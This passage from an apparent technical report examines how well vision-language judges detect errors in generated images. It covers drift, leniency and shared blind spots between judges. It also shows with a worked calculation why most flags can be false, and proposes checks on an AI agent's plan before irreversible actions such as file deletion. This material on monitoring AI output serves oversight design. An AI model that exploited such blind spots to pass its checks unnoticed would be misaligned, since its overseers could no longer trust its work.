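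Replacing the detector with a vision-language model does not prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each version, the scores matched human judgments well for generators older than that version and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer when the style of picture is unfamiliar.

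GenEval's drift made it too strict, but for binding errors a lenient judge is the greater danger. Zhang and colleagues compared four open vision-language models with expert annotators before choosing a judge for their tests of mention order. They measured agreement on 2,400 pictures with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

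which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The other columns show the percentage of edits that each judge accepted in the test where the prompt states who does what.

| Judge | κ | Prompt names subjects left to right | Prompt names them right to left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 89.8 | 82.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 | 90.4 | 83.7 | 6.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 2.0 |
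| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.62 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 7B | 0.47 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 1.7 |

People found swapped actions or roles in 17.5% of the edits with the reversed order, but LLaVA-Critic-R1 found them in only 4.8%. Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B as their judge, and it found nearly the same effect of mention order as people did. With any of the other three judges, the measured effect on edits would have been only about two points, although all three still found a very large effect on the layout of new pictures.

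The judges in *FineGRAIN*, which covers a wider range of errors, did worse. Its own method agreed with people on 67.4% of pictures on average, and VQAScore, with a pass mark of 0.9, agreed on 57.7%. VQAScore did best on colour binding, at 84%. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because people accepted 84% of all the colour-binding pictures, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them just as often. However, the comparison seems to have left out prompts on which every generator succeeded, and without those prompts such a judge would score below 84%. The generators in the paper are now old, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* has human verdicts for about 17 generators, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2, so researchers can repeat the comparison on newer pictures.

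Better generators also make errors that are harder to detect. Abraham and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA and a simple rating from 1 to 5, using GPT-4o as the judge for both. On pictures by FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, which often contained deformed or missing objects, the two methods had ROC-AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92. On pictures by GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, whose errors included reversed relations in otherwise clean scenes, their ROC-AUCs were 0.54 to 0.68. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

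How much better is uncertain, because most of the simple mistakes current models make are still in reading pictures. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounting for 23%. Each question had made at least one model fail during development, so these figures show where errors concentrate but not how common they are. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive reasoning about pictures, errors of perception caused 53% of the 8,573 failures by 24 models, and errors of abstract reasoning caused 5%.

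*VLTest* (2026) looks for cases in which a vision-language model can handle a change to either the image or the question, but fails when both change together. In a sample of these failures, more than half involved attribute binding or spatial arrangement. A model with this weakness would be an unreliable judge of whether an image contains binding errors.

More thinking time helps little on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models answered all four versions of a question correctly four times each. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

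A second judge from another company is of limited help because different models tend to fail on the same pictures. In one set of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts and made 11 errors on the other three combined. Across question sets that at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question.

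*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to miss the same errors in generated pictures. In one condition, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures. In the other, the generator had been improved by further training, and its pictures were used without selection. Three vision-language models from two families judged the results, and all three accepted far more of the wrong pictures in the first condition. The picker had probably already discarded pictures with errors it could detect, leaving errors it could not detect, many of which the other judges also missed.

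The same concern applies to Wang and colleagues' system, which corrects its own pictures. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B supplies the feedback that guides the edits, and GenEval 2 uses the same model for scoring. Wang and colleagues rescored the final pictures with the official evaluator, and the average changed by less than a millionth of a point. This confirms that the scores were calculated correctly, but neither score would reflect an error that Qwen3-VL-8B cannot detect.

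Automatic judges can still be useful. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model's ratings agreed most closely with people's on whether a picture was relevant to its prompt, but the model was too lenient about details such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. Judges can therefore rank generators reasonably well but be poor at finding a single swapped colour in an otherwise good picture.

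### How many flags are false

Even a good judge raises many false alarms when most outputs are right. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and misreads the request in 100 cases. A judge that catches 90% of the misreadings and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs will flag 90 misreadings and 90 correct outputs, so half of its flags are false. It also misses 10 misreadings.

In general, if a share m of outputs are misread, and the judge flags a share s of those and a share f of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

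ms / (ms + (1 − m)f).

| Per 1,000 outputs | Correct flags | False flags | Misreadings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 misread, judge catches 90% | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 misread, judge catches 50% | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 10 misread, judge catches 90% | 9 | 99 | 1 |

The second row shows what might happen if the judge shares the generator's blind spot. A catch rate of half is realistic for a model that checks its own work, since BAGEL identified a failed requirement in 48% of its own failed pictures when Zhai and colleagues asked it about them. This row has fewer flags than the first, so a developer who saw only the flags might conclude that the generator had improved.

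In the third row, the generator is better but the judge is the same, and 92% of the flags are now false. An agent that misreads 3 instructions in 1,000, the earlier estimate for the instruction about Anna and Ben, would make about 30 errors in 10,000. The judge would catch 27 of them and raise 997 false alarms. People who have to read more than 1,000 flags to find 27 errors will probably start to dismiss the flags.

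A second judge could catch 9 of the 10 misreadings that the first judge misses in the first row, but only if the two judges' errors are independent. If both miss the same pictures, all 10 remain. The second judge would add its own false alarms in either case.

LogicVal's checker is a rough real example. On prompts with one requirement, about 15% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures were wrong, and the checker's verdicts matched people's on 90.7% of pictures. Accepting every picture would have matched people's verdicts on about 85%. Together with the published correlation of 0.70, these figures imply that the checker missed about one wrong picture in seven and rejected about one correct picture in twelve. Among 1,000 such pictures, it would flag about 200, a third of them wrongly, and miss about 20 wrong ones.

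### Before the action

A missed error in a picture often does little harm, because the user can look at the cup before using the picture and discard it if the cup is wrong. Every method described above can run after the picture is made and still be in time. The exception is a product that makes thousands of pictures that nobody looks at.

A user may learn of an agent's actions late or never, as when the agent in the earlier example deletes Anna's old copies instead of Ben's. A judge that examined the folders afterwards might detect the error, but it could not restore the files.

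Checks on an agent therefore need to examine its plan. This is easier in one respect than checking a picture, because the plan already lists operations and files. Software can read the owner of each file directly, which avoids the visual perception errors that image judges make. The table shows which methods can work before an agent or robot acts.

| Check | Can it work before the action? | Main weakness |
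|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Yes | The system has to notice that something is unclear |
| Description of the plan | Yes, if it lists the actual files and their owners | The user has to read it |
| One question per atom | Yes, about the plan: "Whose copies will this delete?" | The judge may misread the instruction in the same way |
| Rule and solver | Yes: "every file to delete belongs to Ben" | Someone has to state the rule correctly |
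| Minimal pair | Yes: request plans for both versions and run neither | It misses cases where both plans are swapped |
| Judging the final scene or folder | No | It comes after the damage |

The description has to come from the operations the agent is about to run. If the agent only restates the instruction, it may write "I will delete Ben's old copies" above a list of Anna's files. A description such as "Delete 4 files from Anna's folder", followed by the file names, exposes the error to anyone who reads it. Software that generates the description directly from the planned operations cannot repeat the agent's misreading.

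The rule is most reliable when the user selects it from fields, for example by choosing "Ben" as the owner of the files to delete. If a language model derives the rule from the user's sentence, it may misread the sentence in the same way as the agent, and the solver will then approve the wrong plan. LogicVal's test avoids this translation step.

Asking for confirmation every time has the same drawback as a judge with too many false alarms. If p is the probability that the plan is wrong, L the time lost by carrying out a wrong plan and c the time taken to ask, confirmation is worthwhile when pL > c. Suppose an agent picks the wrong owner once in 1,000 deletions and a confirmation takes half a minute. Asking is worthwhile if a wrong deletion would lose more than 500 minutes of work, a little over eight hours. A loss that large is plausible for a permanent deletion but unlikely for a move that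 the user can reverse. The developer has to estimate p from past errors, because an agent that has silently misread an instruction will not report a higher risk.

Delaying the irreversible step also helps. If deleted files stay in a recoverable folder for 30 days, L is much smaller, and a check that would otherwise come too late can still prevent the loss. But someone has to look within the 30 days, and in Anna's case it might be that nobody knows there is anything to look for.
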